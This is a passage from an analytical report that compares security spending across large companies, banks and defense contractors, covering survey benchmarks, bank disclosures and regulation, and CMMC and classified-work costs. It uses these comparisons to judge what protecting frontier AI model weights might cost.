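A rough check suggests that the method works for large companies. BetaNews' *The rise of the million dollar CISO* reported that CISOs at companies with revenue above $20 billion often manage budgets of over $100 million and teams of more than 200. IANS's *2025 Compensation and Budget for CISOs in Large Enterprises Benchmark Summary Report* found that pay makes up 35% of the budget at large companies on average, and somewhat more at the very largest. Dividing 35% of $100 million among 200 people gives $175,000 each, which is a plausible cost for a security professional in the United States.

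The method overestimates budgets at companies with unusually high pay, such as some AI developers. If each of the 100 team members costs $600,000 instead of $200,000, dividing by 37% gives a budget of $162 million. But software doesn't get more expensive because the people using it earn more. Adding the extra $40 million in pay to the original $54 million gives $94 million, which is probably more accurate.

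Software's share of the average budget rose from 29% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, though half of that increase is a new category for AI tools, so the two years are not fully comparable. Pay's share fell from 39% to 37%, but since budgets grew by 5%, the amount spent on pay would be almost unchanged.

### Why the share falls as companies grow

Small companies spend a larger share of their money on security than big ones. IANS's *How Do You Compare?* (2025) gives 2024 data for 363 organizations with revenue under $1 billion.

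| Measure | Revenue under $50 million | Revenue of $600 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average security budget | $600,000 | $5 million |
| Share of IT budget | 26.1% | 11.6% |
| Share of revenue | More than 2% | About 0.6% |
| Security staff per 100 employees | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Steve Martano, a partner at Artico Search, explained in IANS's *How Security Budgets Break Down* (2022) that every organization needs to spend a baseline amount on security, which is a bigger share of a small budget. He said that once a company has covered this baseline, the rest of its security spending grows more in proportion to its size.

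Security spending in the table is fairly close to $500,000 a year plus 0.55% of revenue. By this formula, a company with $25 million in revenue would spend about $640,000, or 2.6% of revenue, and one with $800 million would spend $4.9 million, or 0.6%. The share would then level off, so that a company with $10 billion would still spend 0.56%.

Actual spending at the largest companies seems to be lower than that. In *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, Jones (2026) reported that security budgets in the 2026 IANS survey ranged from about $1 million at companies with up to $100 million in revenue to more than $30 million at those with over $10 billion. Thirty million dollars is 0.3% of $10 billion. Some budgets in the top group could be much larger, and the $100 million budgets that BetaNews described come to 0.5% of $20 billion. Still, the share of revenue spent on security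 probably keeps falling as companies grow, even after the baseline has stopped mattering much. Large buyers get discounts, and one monitoring team can watch many more machines. Big retailers and manufacturers may also have a lot of revenue that doesn't depend on additional computers.

Security's share of headcount varies less with company size than its share of revenue does. From the smaller companies in the table to the larger ones, the headcount share falls by 40% and the revenue share by at least 70%. Even at the smaller companies, the headcount share is far below the 5–10% of employees that Anthropic expected to need for security and related work.

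The overall average of 0.69% is a poor benchmark for any particular company because the percentage varies with company size. A startup that matches the average probably spends much less than other startups, and a company with $20 billion in revenue that matches it probably spends more than most companies its size.

### Technology companies

IANS's *Tech Sector Sees Compensation Gaps and Expanding Roles* (2025) found that technology companies spent far larger shares of their IT budgets and revenue on security than companies in other industries did. Their security budgets grew by 9% in 2024. SC Media reported that security's share of IT spending, apparently in this sector, rose from 10.4% in 2020 to 19.4% in 2023 and almost 25% in 2024.

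Some of this difference is probably due to company size. The 2023 survey included 149 technology companies, and IANS's *The Compensation Budget and Satisfaction Benchmark for Tech CISOs* (2024) reports that about half were backed by venture capital or owned by their founders, typically with no more than $100 million in revenue. Companies that small spend a high share in any industry. Only 30% were publicly traded, generally with revenue above $1 billion. A figure for the publicly traded companies alone would be a much better comparison for a frontier AI developer than the sector average.

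Customers may also push technology companies to spend more. A company that stores other businesses' data often has to convince them it is secure before they will sign a contract. This would raise spending at technology companies of any size, but the published averages can't separate this effect from the effect of being small.

### An average is not a standard

Even a perfect survey would show only what companies spend, and they could all be spending too little. Budgets seem to depend heavily on what companies can afford, though attackers are no less dangerous when a company's finances worsen. Among CISOs whose budgets shrank in 2026, 78% cited companywide cost-cutting, according to Hinton. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the survey report as naming ownership and financial performance as the two organizational factors that matter most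 for budget growth. Risk has some influence too, since 48% of CISOs with growing budgets cited increased business or operational risk.

Only 11% of CISOs in the 2025 IANS survey said their organization had adequate security staff, and 53% said their team was somewhat or significantly understaffed. Managers in most departments would probably like more people, so this is weak evidence of real shortages. In the 2024 survey, 52% of CISOs were satisfied with their budgets and 28% were dissatisfied.

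A low spending ratio isn't always a sign of weak security. According to ITPro, Gartner found that some of the 20% of businesses that spent the least were insecure and underspending, while others were secure because they ran their IT well and had fewer vulnerabilities.

Benchmarks give a board a starting point. Most directors can't judge whether a company needs a second monitoring team, but they can see that it spends a fifth of what similar companies do and ask why. For example, a company with $800 million in revenue and a $1 million security budget spends about 0.13%, compared with 0.6% for others its size. It may have a good reason, such as having very few computers or counting its security engineers in another budget. If it doesn't, the board has found a problem it might otherwise have missed. David Wagner, a research director at Avasant, argues that solid data can also reassure a company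 that it isn't wasting money.

I find this reply convincing for extreme cases, if the comparison uses medians or percentiles for companies of similar size in the same industry. The comparison is much less helpful for a company near the middle, and it can't reveal a problem that all the companies in a group share. It also depends on the companies facing roughly the same attackers. Most companies in these surveys mainly face criminals looking for money, so their budgets are weak evidence of what it costs to keep a state from stealing model weights.

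## How much do large banks spend, and how far does regulation drive it?

Unlike frontier AI developers, a few large banks have disclosed what they spend on security. Bank of America spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.9% of its revenue. JPMorgan Chase last gave a total in 2019, when it was spending about $600 million a year, or 0.5%. Regulators make banks run security programs and can punish them for weak ones, but none of the main rules sets a minimum percentage for security spending. The rules probably affect what banks buy and how quickly they fix known problems more than how much they spend in total.

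### What the banks have disclosed

Bank of America spends around $1 billion a year on cybersecurity and $13 billion on technology, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of America to Invest $4bn in Digital Transformation*, a report on the bank's November 2025 investor day. *A letter to shareholders from Chair and CEO Brian Moynihan* (Moynihan, 2026) gives revenue of $113.1 billion for 2025 and a workforce of more than 213,000. Security therefore costs the bank about $4,700 per employee. If all security spending comes from the technology budget, it accounts for 7.7% of that budget.

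Bank of America spends 0.9% of its revenue on security, above the 0.69% average in the IANS survey, even though the share usually falls as companies grow. Security makes up 7.7% of its technology spending, below the survey's 10.9%. The two comparisons differ because the bank spends a large share of its revenue, 11.5%, on technology.

The quoted figure has barely changed in years. Moynihan told CNBC in 2021 that the bank was spending over $1 billion, up from $300–400 million when he took over about eleven years earlier, according to Retail Banker International. If the bank spent the same amount in 2025, inflation had cut the budget's value by about a sixth since 2021. But executives who say "about a billion" are rounding, so actual spending could have risen by $100 million or more while they still described it the same way.

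JPMorgan's last public total for cybersecurity dates from April 2019, when chief executive Jamie Dimon's letter to shareholders gave spending of about $600 million and a staff of 3,000 (National Mortgage Professional, *Dimon Cites Cybersecurity as “Biggest Threat” to Financial Services*, 2019). SecurityWeek's *With $600 Million Cybersecurity Budget, JPMorgan Chief Endorses AI and Cloud* reports that the bank's revenue the previous year was $111.5 billion. The bank had about 256,000 employees and a technology budget of roughly $11 billion at the time, so security accounted for around 5.5% of technology spending and 1.2% of headcount.

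JPMorgan's revenue had grown to $185.6 billion by 2025 (Dimon, 2026), and EMARKETER's *Dimon frames AI as a core strategic priority for JPMorgan* put its technology spending that year at $18 billion. If the bank still spends the same share of revenue on security as in 2018, it now spends about $1.0 billion. If its share matches Bank of America's, it spends about $1.6 billion.

| Bank and year | Security spending | Share of revenue | Share of technology spending |
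|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, 2025 | About $1 billion | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| JPMorgan, 2018 | About $600 million | 0.5% | About 5.5% |
| JPMorgan, 2025 (estimate) | $1.0–1.6 billion | 0.5–0.9% | 6–9% |

Parks (2024), in *JPMorgan To Invest $15 billion Annually In Fight Against Cybercrime*, reported a figure 25 times what Dimon had given five years earlier. The Wealth Advisor's *JPMorgan Bolsters Security With $15B Investment* shows that $15 billion was the bank's entire technology budget, which also paid for 62,000 technologists. Comparing an AI developer's security spending with that figure would therefore exaggerate any gap.

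Staff numbers are just as hard to compare. *Cultivating a Mission-Driven Security Mindset* (McClure, 2023), an article that JPMorgan sponsored, put the bank's Cybersecurity and Technology Controls team at nearly 2,500 people, or about 0.8% of employees. Dimon's 2019 count of 3,000 may well have included people in other departments who worked on security, so the lower 2023 figure probably doesn't mean that the bank cut its security staff. By either count, the share is far below Anthropic's 5–10%, though JPMorgan's team is large in absolute terms, with more than half as many people as a company of 4,000 employees.

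Other large banks tend to describe their security efforts without saying how much they spend, and the latest public edition of the best-known survey of financial firms appears to be from 2020. In that survey, Deloitte and FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share security information, found that firms spent an average of 10.9% of their IT budgets, 0.48% of their revenue and about $2,700 per employee on security. The year before, the averages were 10.1%, 0.34% and $2,300. The share of revenue rose by about 40% in a year while spending per employee rose by only 15%, so part of the increase in the share of revenue is probably due to a change in which firms responded.

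### From a rule to a purchase

Rules for banks mostly require them to have a working security program and let them decide how much to spend on it. Under joint guidelines that US banking agencies issued in 2001, each bank must have a written program suited to its size and complexity. Its board must approve the program, and the bank must assess its risks, test its defenses and oversee its suppliers.

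New York's financial regulator went further in 2017 with a rule called Part 500, which it tightened in 2023. Each company under the rule must name a chief information security officer. Every April, that officer and the company's top executive must sign a statement that either certifies the company materially complied during the previous year or acknowledges that it did not and gives a timetable for any remaining fixes. Having to sign gives both of them a personal reason to ask for security money before the deadline. Part 500 covers companies with New York state licenses, which can include affiliates of JPMorgan and Bank of America. It doesn't directly cover the two companies' main banks, which have national charters and answer to federal agencies.

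The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to report serious technology incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Firms selected by supervisors must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years.

DORA requires a bank's board to set and review an "appropriate" budget, and Part 500 requires it to confirm that management has allocated "sufficient resources". Neither these rules nor the US guidelines give a percentage, so a bank that spends 2% of its revenue on security can fail to comply even if another complies at 0.3%.

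Large banks' security spending usually follows from an examination. Suppose examiners find that 300 of a bank's servers run software that its maker no longer patches. They write a formal finding, and the bank's managers have to respond with a plan and a deadline. The bank then buys new servers and hires people to move its programs onto them, and its internal auditors check the result before the examiners return. If the bank misses the deadline, the agency can issue a public order and then a fine. Few managers want to explain such an order to investors, so banks do most of the spending before any penalty.

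Capital One moved much of its computing to the cloud, and in 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million people. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, concluded that Capital One had broken the joint guidelines by failing to assess the risks properly before the move. In August 2020 the OCC fined the bank $80 million and ordered it to improve its controls. It lifted the order two years later. The fine was about 0.3% of a year's revenue, and repairing the controls under examiners' supervision may well have cost more.

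New York's fines are often smaller still. In January 2025 the state fined PayPal $2 million, partly for failing to put qualified people in important security jobs. PayPal's revenue is around $30 billion a year. Regulators can fine banks far more for other failures. According to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), Bank of America agreed in October 2026 to a $1.21 billion settlement with the US Treasury's financial crimes unit over money laundering, more than it spends on security in a year. Fear of a penalty that large gives a bank a strong reason to pay for better controls, but security failures have rarely cost so much.

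The Bank of England takes a more practical approach with CBEST, a program of simulated attacks that it has run since 2014. Supervisors and the bank being tested first agree which of its services matter most, such as payments. A specialist firm then studies which criminals or states would plausibly attack that bank, and how. Hired testers imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems, and only a handful of its employees know about the test. Afterwards the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses the testers exploited, and its supervisors follow up on it. The repairs probably cost much more than the test.

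### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were testing it that month, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*. Dimon told analysts that JPMorgan was well protected and that "we spend a lot of money", but that AI had made the job harder. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, said the bank was accelerating its investment. Neither man gave a figure. When an interviewer asked Dimon later that month for his top concerns, he answered "cyber" at once, according to Pringle (2026) in *For years, the risk Jamie Dimon was most concerned about was geopolitics*.

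The new models made flaws much cheaper to find and exploit, but fixing them still took a lot of work. *Patchmageddon* (Cembalest, 2026), a paper from JPMorgan's asset management business, cited Anthropic's finding that Mythos could turn a known flaw into a working attack in under a day for less than $2,000. It also cited estimates that only about 7,500 of the 48,185 flaws disclosed in 2025 had been patched, and that a patch already existed in roughly 60% of breaches. A bank may have thousands of programs that depend on each other, and it has to check that a patch to one doesn't break the rest.

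Bank of America has given the most detail about its response. It hired about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to work alongside some 3,000 of its own technical staff, according to *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026). Moynihan told CNBC that the bank had worried it could not deal with all of Mythos's findings quickly enough alone. He put the cost at just over $200 million, but this included work on money-laundering controls, and he did not give separate figures. Even if all of it went on patching, the bank's security spending would have risen by about a fifth, to 1.1% of the previous year's revenue. Moynihan expected the cost to fall over time.

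That sum may leave out much of the effort. If the 3,000 employees cost $150,000 a year each and spent half their time on patching for six months, their pay for that work would come to about $113 million, most of which was probably already in the technology budget. The contractors don't appear in the bank's headcount. Anthropic's 150 borrowed engineers raise the same accounting problem on a smaller scale.

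HSBC's chief information officer told staff around the start of December that the bank would also redirect its technology teams toward defending it against cyberattacks, according to *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation. Some of the new money comes from AI budgets rather than security budgets. In a KPMG survey that CIO Dive reported in 2026, 80% of banking executives included cyber and data security in their AI budgets. JPMorgan's technology budget for 2026 is about $19.8 billion, 10% more than the year before, but it largely predates the reaction to Mythos and the bank has not said how much of it is for security.

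Some bankers resent paying for frontier AI to defend their systems. Jamie Dimon compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists" (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Jamie Dimon Says It's Like "Buying A Fire Extinguisher From The Arsonists"*). One bank chief told the Financial Times that their bank had switched to cheaper models for almost everything except fixing the weaknesses that frontier models had exposed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had taken costly steps for safety, such as delaying the release of Mythos to give defenders more time.

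An executive at a large US bank expected the cost of upgrading its systems to exceed the savings the bank had promised from AI. By contrast, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, expected AI projects to bring in $250–300 million in 2026, somewhat more than the bank's combined spending on patching and money-laundering controls. But that comparison excludes another cost that could become the largest of the three.

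Regulators had asked banks to replace their encryption with methods that can withstand future quantum computers by 2035, and by 2031 for the most important systems. Around the start of December, the US National Security Agency warned that new discoveries announced by technology companies were a significant threat to existing encryption. Katharine Braddick, who heads the UK's bank supervisor, told lawmakers that the risk might now come from frontier AI. BCG estimated that an orderly change would cost the world's banks about $12 billion and a rushed one $25 billion. Over the nine years to 2035, the orderly change would cost the whole industry about $1.3 billion a year, not much more than Bank of America alone spends on security. If banks had to finish in three years, the rushed change would cost over $8 billion a year.

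Hurrying can lead to mistakes. 中财网's *摩根大通CEO戴蒙警告：匆忙防御AI威胁将致10倍错误* (2026) reports a speech in which Dimon said that companies were changing their systems ten times as fast as before, with staff who had been working intensely for half a year, and that errors could also rise tenfold. He gave a recent outage at JPMorgan as an example, which he blamed on a faulty software update, not an attack. His "tenfold" is surely a rough guess, but the general point seems right. A bigger budget can pay for more engineers, but they still have to learn the systems before they can change them safely.

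### Rules or threats?

The events of 2026 are some of the best evidence on how far regulation drives spending. Bank of America hired its contractors because a new tool had found real flaws in its software, and no new rule seems to have forced it to. The threat made the work urgent, although supervisors encouraged it and existing rules already required banks to deal with serious flaws.

Encryption is an even clearer case because the rule-makers moved first. They set a distant deadline with no examination to back it, and banks apparently did very little in response. A group of cyber experts from the G7 countries had set the 2035 date early in the year, yet 董 cites European Banking Authority data showing that only 8% of EU banks had drawn up a plan for the change. Hong Kong's regulator scored its banks' readiness at 2.3 out of 10, and half of them had no formal plan.

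The older record is harder to interpret. Bank of America's spending roughly tripled between 2010 and 2021, but both Part 500 and a large increase in attacks came in the middle of that period. JPMorgan also had reason to spend more after its 2014 breach. The stricter version of Part 500 and then DORA took effect between 2023 and 2025, and Bank of America's rounded figure of $1 billion did not visibly change. Infosecurity Magazine's *JPMorgan’s CISO on Overcoming Surging Threats and Regulatory Hurdles in Finance* describes threats as having forced financial firms to strengthen their defenses, and new rules like DORA as having added to the pressure. That order, with threats first and regulation second, fits the evidence fairly well for the largest banks, but a small bank that has never had a serious attack may spend mostly to satisfy examiners.

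Regulation also adds costs that do little for security. JPMorgan's security chief has to comply with differing rules in more than 60 countries, according to TechTarget's *JPMorgan Chase CISO explains why he's an 'AI optimist'*. Some of the bank's security staff must spend time showing several regulators the same defenses in different formats. An AI developer with a few offices would need fewer people for this work, so part of a bank's security budget has no equivalent at such a developer.

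A more precise answer is difficult because US examiners' findings are confidential. Outsiders see the few cases that end in a public order, but none that a bank fixed quietly. If confidential findings prompt most of the fixes, regulation matters more than it appears from the public record.

### How well banks compare with AI developers

Banks know a lot about what security is worth to them because criminals try to steal from them every day. If a $50 million fraud system cuts a bank's yearly losses by $80 million, the bank can see that it paid off and decide whether to buy another. An AI developer has no such record of losses. Banks have also adjusted their budgets in response to thousands of small losses, so those budgets are a poor guide to what it takes to prevent one enormous loss.

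Banks can also often undo the damage. In 2016, hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fraudulent requests to move nearly $1 billion out of an account belonging to Bangladesh's central bank. Most of the transfers never went through, one bank returned $20 million, and the thieves got away with $81 million. Banks can insure against some losses. A developer can't reverse a theft of weights and may not be able to insure against it. The closest thing a bank has to stolen weights is stolen customer records, which it can't recall either, but those records don't give its rivals the ability to do its work.

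The two kinds of company also have very different cost structures. The invented developer from earlier has $10 billion in revenue and spends $8.5 billion on technology, including compute, and $200 million on security. It would spend $88 million on security if it matched Bank of America's share of revenue, but about $650 million if it matched the bank's share of technology spending, so its actual budget looks generous by the first measure and far too small by the second. The bank also has to protect 3,600 branches and about 15,000 cash machines, which the developer doesn't need.

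The largest difference between banks and AI developers may be how closely outsiders can check their security. Whatever a bank spends, examiners can read its internal reports, question its staff and require it to fix problems. AI developers face some legal duties, including the EU AI Act's requirement of adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. But no agency appears to examine a developer's protection of its model weights as regularly and closely as examiners inspect a large bank. Banks must vet their technology suppliers, which now include AI developers, but a bank will mainly ask whether its own data is safe and has little reason to care whether a foreign state could copy the model.

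CBEST would transfer to AI developers better than any of the spending percentages. A supervisor could choose a likely attacker, such as a criminal group or a state's hacking unit, and have testers use that attacker's methods to try to reach a developer's weights. Copying a dummy file from the same storage could count as success, so the testers would not need to remove the real weights. Developers already hire outsiders for simulated attacks, but they choose the scope and can keep the results private. Under a CBEST-style program, the supervisor would know whether the attack worked and could insist on repairs.

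## What does security cost defense contractors that hold classified or controlled work?

Like frontier AI developers, and more than banks, defense contractors face foreign states that try to steal their technology and not just their money. They work under two sets of security rules. One covers sensitive but unclassified government information, and the Defense Department has published detailed estimates of some of its costs. A larger company would pay about $39,000 a year to get and keep the usual certificate, but over $11 million a year at first for extra protection against the most capable attackers. The other set covers classified information, and the last official cost totals for it date from 2017. Neither set requires contractors to spend a certain percentage of revenue on security, and contractors can pass much of the cost on to the government.

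### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that law or policy requires the government to protect, such as technical drawings of a weapon's parts. Since the end of 2017, defense contractors that hold it have had to follow 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which cover areas such as login security and staff training. For years the Department of Defense mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied.

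The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program adds checks. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2024), sets three levels.

| Level | Who must meet it | Requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies that hold only routine contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Companies that hold CUI | 110 | Self-assessment or outside assessment every three years |
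| 3 | A small group on high-priority programs | 110 plus 24 more | Outside assessment, then a government one, every three years |

Contractors must pass the requirements down to any subcontractor that handles the same kinds of information. Companies that sell the Department only ordinary commercial products are exempt. The Department estimated in 2024 that its supply chain had about 220,000 companies. A year later it expected its contract rule to affect more than 337,000, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, so it may not know precisely how many suppliers it has.

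Some companies face stricter demands than the rule was meant to impose. The think tank CSIS reports in *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* that large contractors often require Level 2 from small suppliers that hold no CUI, in case they need to share some later. This protects the large contractor from breaking the rules, but the supplier has to pay to comply.

The Department began requiring self-assessments in contracts on November 10, 2025, when the acquisition rule in the Federal Register (2025) took effect. It planned to require outside assessments for many CUI contractors in November 2026, add Level 3 in November 2027 and apply the whole program in November 2028. On July 13, 2026, it suspended every phase after the first. In a memo that Holland & Knight (2026) quote, the chief information officer attributed the suspension to "significant and often prohibitive burdens"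 on contractors, especially small ones.

There was also a shortage of assessors. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. The Department's cost estimate allowed 120 hours of assessors' time for a small company. If all 633 assessors spent 1,800 hours a year on these assessments, they could assess about 9,500 small companies annually. The Small Business Administration said in a July news release (SBA (2026)) that the second phase would affect more than 120,000 small companies, or 40,000 a year on a three-year cycle. Some of them would have needed only a self-assessment, but the shortage still looks severe.

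For now, program managers can ask only for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, according to *CMMC Updates* (2026), a paper from the North Carolina business center NCMBC. The Department made the change by memo, so the regulations remain in force and the Department could presumably restart the program without writing new ones. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and affirm every year that they comply. The government still carries out some assessments itself.

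A task force was due to recommend reforms in mid-September. On September 9, officials were still reading more than 1,100 responses from industry (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). As of early December, the later phases appear to still be on hold.

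### What the Department expects it to cost

The 2024 rule has separate estimates for small companies and for all others.

| Level and type of check | Larger company, first year | Larger company, later years | Small company, first year | Small company, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | $4,042 | $4,042 | $5,977 | $5,977 |
| Level 2, self-assessment | $43,403 | $2,712 | $34,277 | $1,459 |
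| Level 2, outside assessment | $112,345 | $2,712 | $101,752 | $1,459 |
| Level 3, on top of Level 2 | $25.3 million | $4.1 million | $3.2 million | $490,000 |

Companies at Levels 2 and 3 would pay for a new assessment every three years. The Department estimated higher Level 1 costs for small companies than for larger ones because it assumed small companies would hire an outside technician at $260 an hour, while larger ones would use their own specialist at $97.

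The Level 1 and Level 2 figures cover only the cost of proving that the protections exist. The Department left out the cost of the protections because contractors should have had them for years. A company that doesn't have them may need new login tools, encryption or a separate network for CUI, and staff to run them. CSIS notes that this work can cost more than the assessment.

The SBA puts the total at up to $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the SBA and the Department are describing the same sort of company, the Department left out or underestimated roughly $490,000 of the higher figure. The two agencies also seem to disagree about how much an outside assessment adds, which is about $205,000 by the SBA's figures and $67,000 by the Department's. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) had already told the Department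 that its estimates were too low. But the SBA exists to speak for small businesses, and its $593,800 is what costs "can reach", so a typical company may well pay less.

Level 3 is more useful for comparison with AI developers because its estimate does include the cost of protections. The Department of Defense selected 24 extra requirements to reduce the risk from skilled, well-resourced attackers. Its experts estimated that a larger company would pay $21.1 million once to put them in place and $4.12 million a year to maintain them. Few other official figures cover the cost of protecting a company against such attackers.

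The invented AI developer from earlier, which spends $200 million a year on security, could pay the first-year bill with 13% of its budget. Protecting its model weights from a state could cost more, because a contractor can put its CUI on a small separate network and apply the requirements only there, while an AI developer has to keep its weights on the large computing clusters that serve its customers. The estimate is also for reducing the risk, a lower standard than SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale.

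### The cost for a mid-sized contractor

The table shows average costs over the first three years for a hypothetical contractor with $200 million in annual revenue. The contractor doesn't qualify as a small business and needs a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. Because it has neglected some of the 110 requirements, it spends $1.5 million on a separate network for CUI and $600,000 a year to run it.

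| What the company pays for | Cost per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment and yearly affirmations | $39,000 | 0.02% |
| The same, plus the missing protections | $1.14 million | 0.57% |
| The same, plus Level 3 | $12.3 million | 6.2% |

Certification is a trivial expense for this company if its network already has the required protections. Adding the missing protections costs almost 30 times as much as the certificate and brings the total close to 0.5% of revenue, the share JPMorgan spent on all its cybersecurity in 2018. Level 3 would raise the total to 6.2% of revenue, though this would fall to about 2.4% once the company had paid the one-time costs. Very few companies of this size would need Level 3.

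A small supplier with $5 million in annual revenue would pay about $35,000 a year for the outside assessment and affirmations, or 0.7% of revenue. The SBA's figure of $593,800 would be 12% of the supplier's annual revenue. Like the baseline costs in the IANS survey, most of these expenses don't shrink in proportion to the company. A small contractor could give up defense work over a percentage of revenue that a large one would hardly notice.

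### Classified work

Companies that do classified work belong to the National Industrial Security Program, whose rules are in 32 CFR Part 117. To join, a company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for a contract that requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the program for the Pentagon and many other agencies, then investigates who owns and controls the company. The company's top managers also need clearances. Foreign owners may have to leave control of the classified business to a board of cleared US citizens.

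Employees need their own clearances before they can see classified information. The government pays for the background investigations, but these can take months, and the contractor may have to pay a new employee to do less useful work in the meantime.

Contractors keep classified papers in approved safes or in alarmed rooms with controlled entry. The most sensitive intelligence must stay in specially accredited rooms with soundproof walls and a ban on phones. The government must authorize each computer system before it handles classified data, and these systems normally have no connection to the public internet. The facilities and systems are expensive to build, and they slow work because engineers can't take classified work home or look things up online at the same desk.

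Each cleared company must also have a security officer and an insider threat program, which combines warning signs from managers, personnel files and computer monitoring. The Pentagon extended the insider threat requirement to contractors in 2016. Three years earlier, Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, had taken a huge number of files from the National Security Agency, even though he had been vetted and held a clearance.

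DCSA inspects cleared companies and rates their security from superior to unsatisfactory. A company with an unsatisfactory rating can lose its clearance, and with it the right to do classified work. For a company that depends on classified contracts, this is a much bigger threat than the fines regulators usually impose on banks for weak security.

### The last official totals

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, used to publish yearly estimates of what it cost to protect classified information. It estimated the government's own cost at about $18.4 billion in fiscal 2017, up from just under $10 billion five years earlier. The largest share went to protecting classified computer systems.

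ISOO reported contractors' costs separately, based on a sample of companies. They came to a little over $1 billion a year for much of the 2010s. That averages about $90,000 for each of the roughly 13,000 cleared sites at the time, though a shipyard that builds submarines must have spent far more than a consultancy that held few classified documents. The total was about 0.4% of the Pentagon's contract spending, which was around $300 billion a year. Many of those contracts involved no classified work, so the share for classified contracts alone was higher.

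The contractors' total is surprisingly small next to the government's, probably in part because the government pays for investigations and for the buildings and networks where many contractors' employees work. Another likely reason is that a company may not record a researcher's lost time, or the wages of a guard it would have employed anyway, as a cost of secrecy.

ISOO appears to have last published totals for fiscal 2017. It then overhauled the data it collected from agencies, apparently because it doubted the figures were accurate or useful. Those doubts are a reason for caution with the old totals too. Nobody seems to have published a replacement, so there is no official figure for the years since Part 117 took effect in 2021.

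### Who pays

CSIS describes three ways a contractor can charge the government for security. It can bill a cost, such as an alarmed room for a single project, directly to the contract that needs it. It can put shared costs, like the security officer's salary, into overhead and charge each contract a portion. Or it can estimate the cost in advance and include it in a fixed-price bid.

How much of its security spending a contractor recovers depends on the kind of contract. Suppose the $200 million contractor puts its $1.14 million a year for Level 2 into overhead and spreads it evenly across its business. Half of its work is on government contracts that reimburse its costs, 40% is on fixed-price government contracts and 10% is for commercial customers. The government repays $570,000 through the cost-reimbursement contracts if its auditors accept the costs as reasonable. The company recovers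 $456,000 through the fixed-price contracts only if it included the expense in its bids. The remaining $114,000 has to come from commercial customers or profit.

The company therefore bears as much as $570,000 a year at first, or 0.29% of revenue, and perhaps only $114,000, or 0.06%, once it has replaced its old fixed-price contracts. Its reported security spending would be 0.57% of revenue throughout. Customers of a bank, or of an AI developer selling subscriptions, would have no duty to repay such spending. When a contractor spends a high share of revenue on security, it may show mainly that the government wanted the protection and agreed to pay for it.

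Contractors still have reasons to limit what they spend. Higher overhead raises their next bid, and a rival with lower costs may win. During the rulemaking, companies asked the Pentagon to state that it would reimburse the cost of repeat assessments, but it declined to do so. The Pentagon may still reimburse them, but a small company can hardly count on it. CSIS points out that a newcomer may have to pay for its network and assessment before it wins any defense work, while established contractors already have theirs.

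### Does compliance buy security?

In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for a Navy undersea warfare center, The Washington Post reported that June. The data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines. The contractor had kept it on an unclassified network, although officials said the material could count as classified when combined. The deadline for meeting the NIST requirements had passed weeks before the theft.

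The 2024 rule cites US agencies' findings that Russian state hackers regularly targeted cleared contractors from at least January 2020 to February 2022. The hackers obtained information about the development and deployment of US weapons, all from unclassified systems.

Many contractors weren't following the 110 requirements, so neither case shows that the requirements don't work. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the required protections. According to CSIS, a 2022 review of ten research contractors found that all ten were violating the NIST standards. These audits are much stronger evidence against relying on companies' own assurances than against the requirements.

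The government can punish false assurances under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Whistleblowers can sue under the Act and keep part of the proceeds. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, agreed in 2022 to pay $9 million after a former cybersecurity manager sued. Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought one of Raytheon's businesses, agreed in 2025 to pay $8.4 million over allegations that an internal system used on 29 contracts did not meet the requirements.

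A contractor's self-assessment can be far from accurate. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a smaller contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually −142. It didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

An $8.4 million settlement could cost a small contractor far more than the outside assessment that would have exposed the problem, but it is only about 0.01% of a year's revenue for Raytheon's parent, RTX. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore strongest for contractors with small budgets, and it depends on someone inside the company speaking up. The government relies on that threat even more while outside assessments are on hold.

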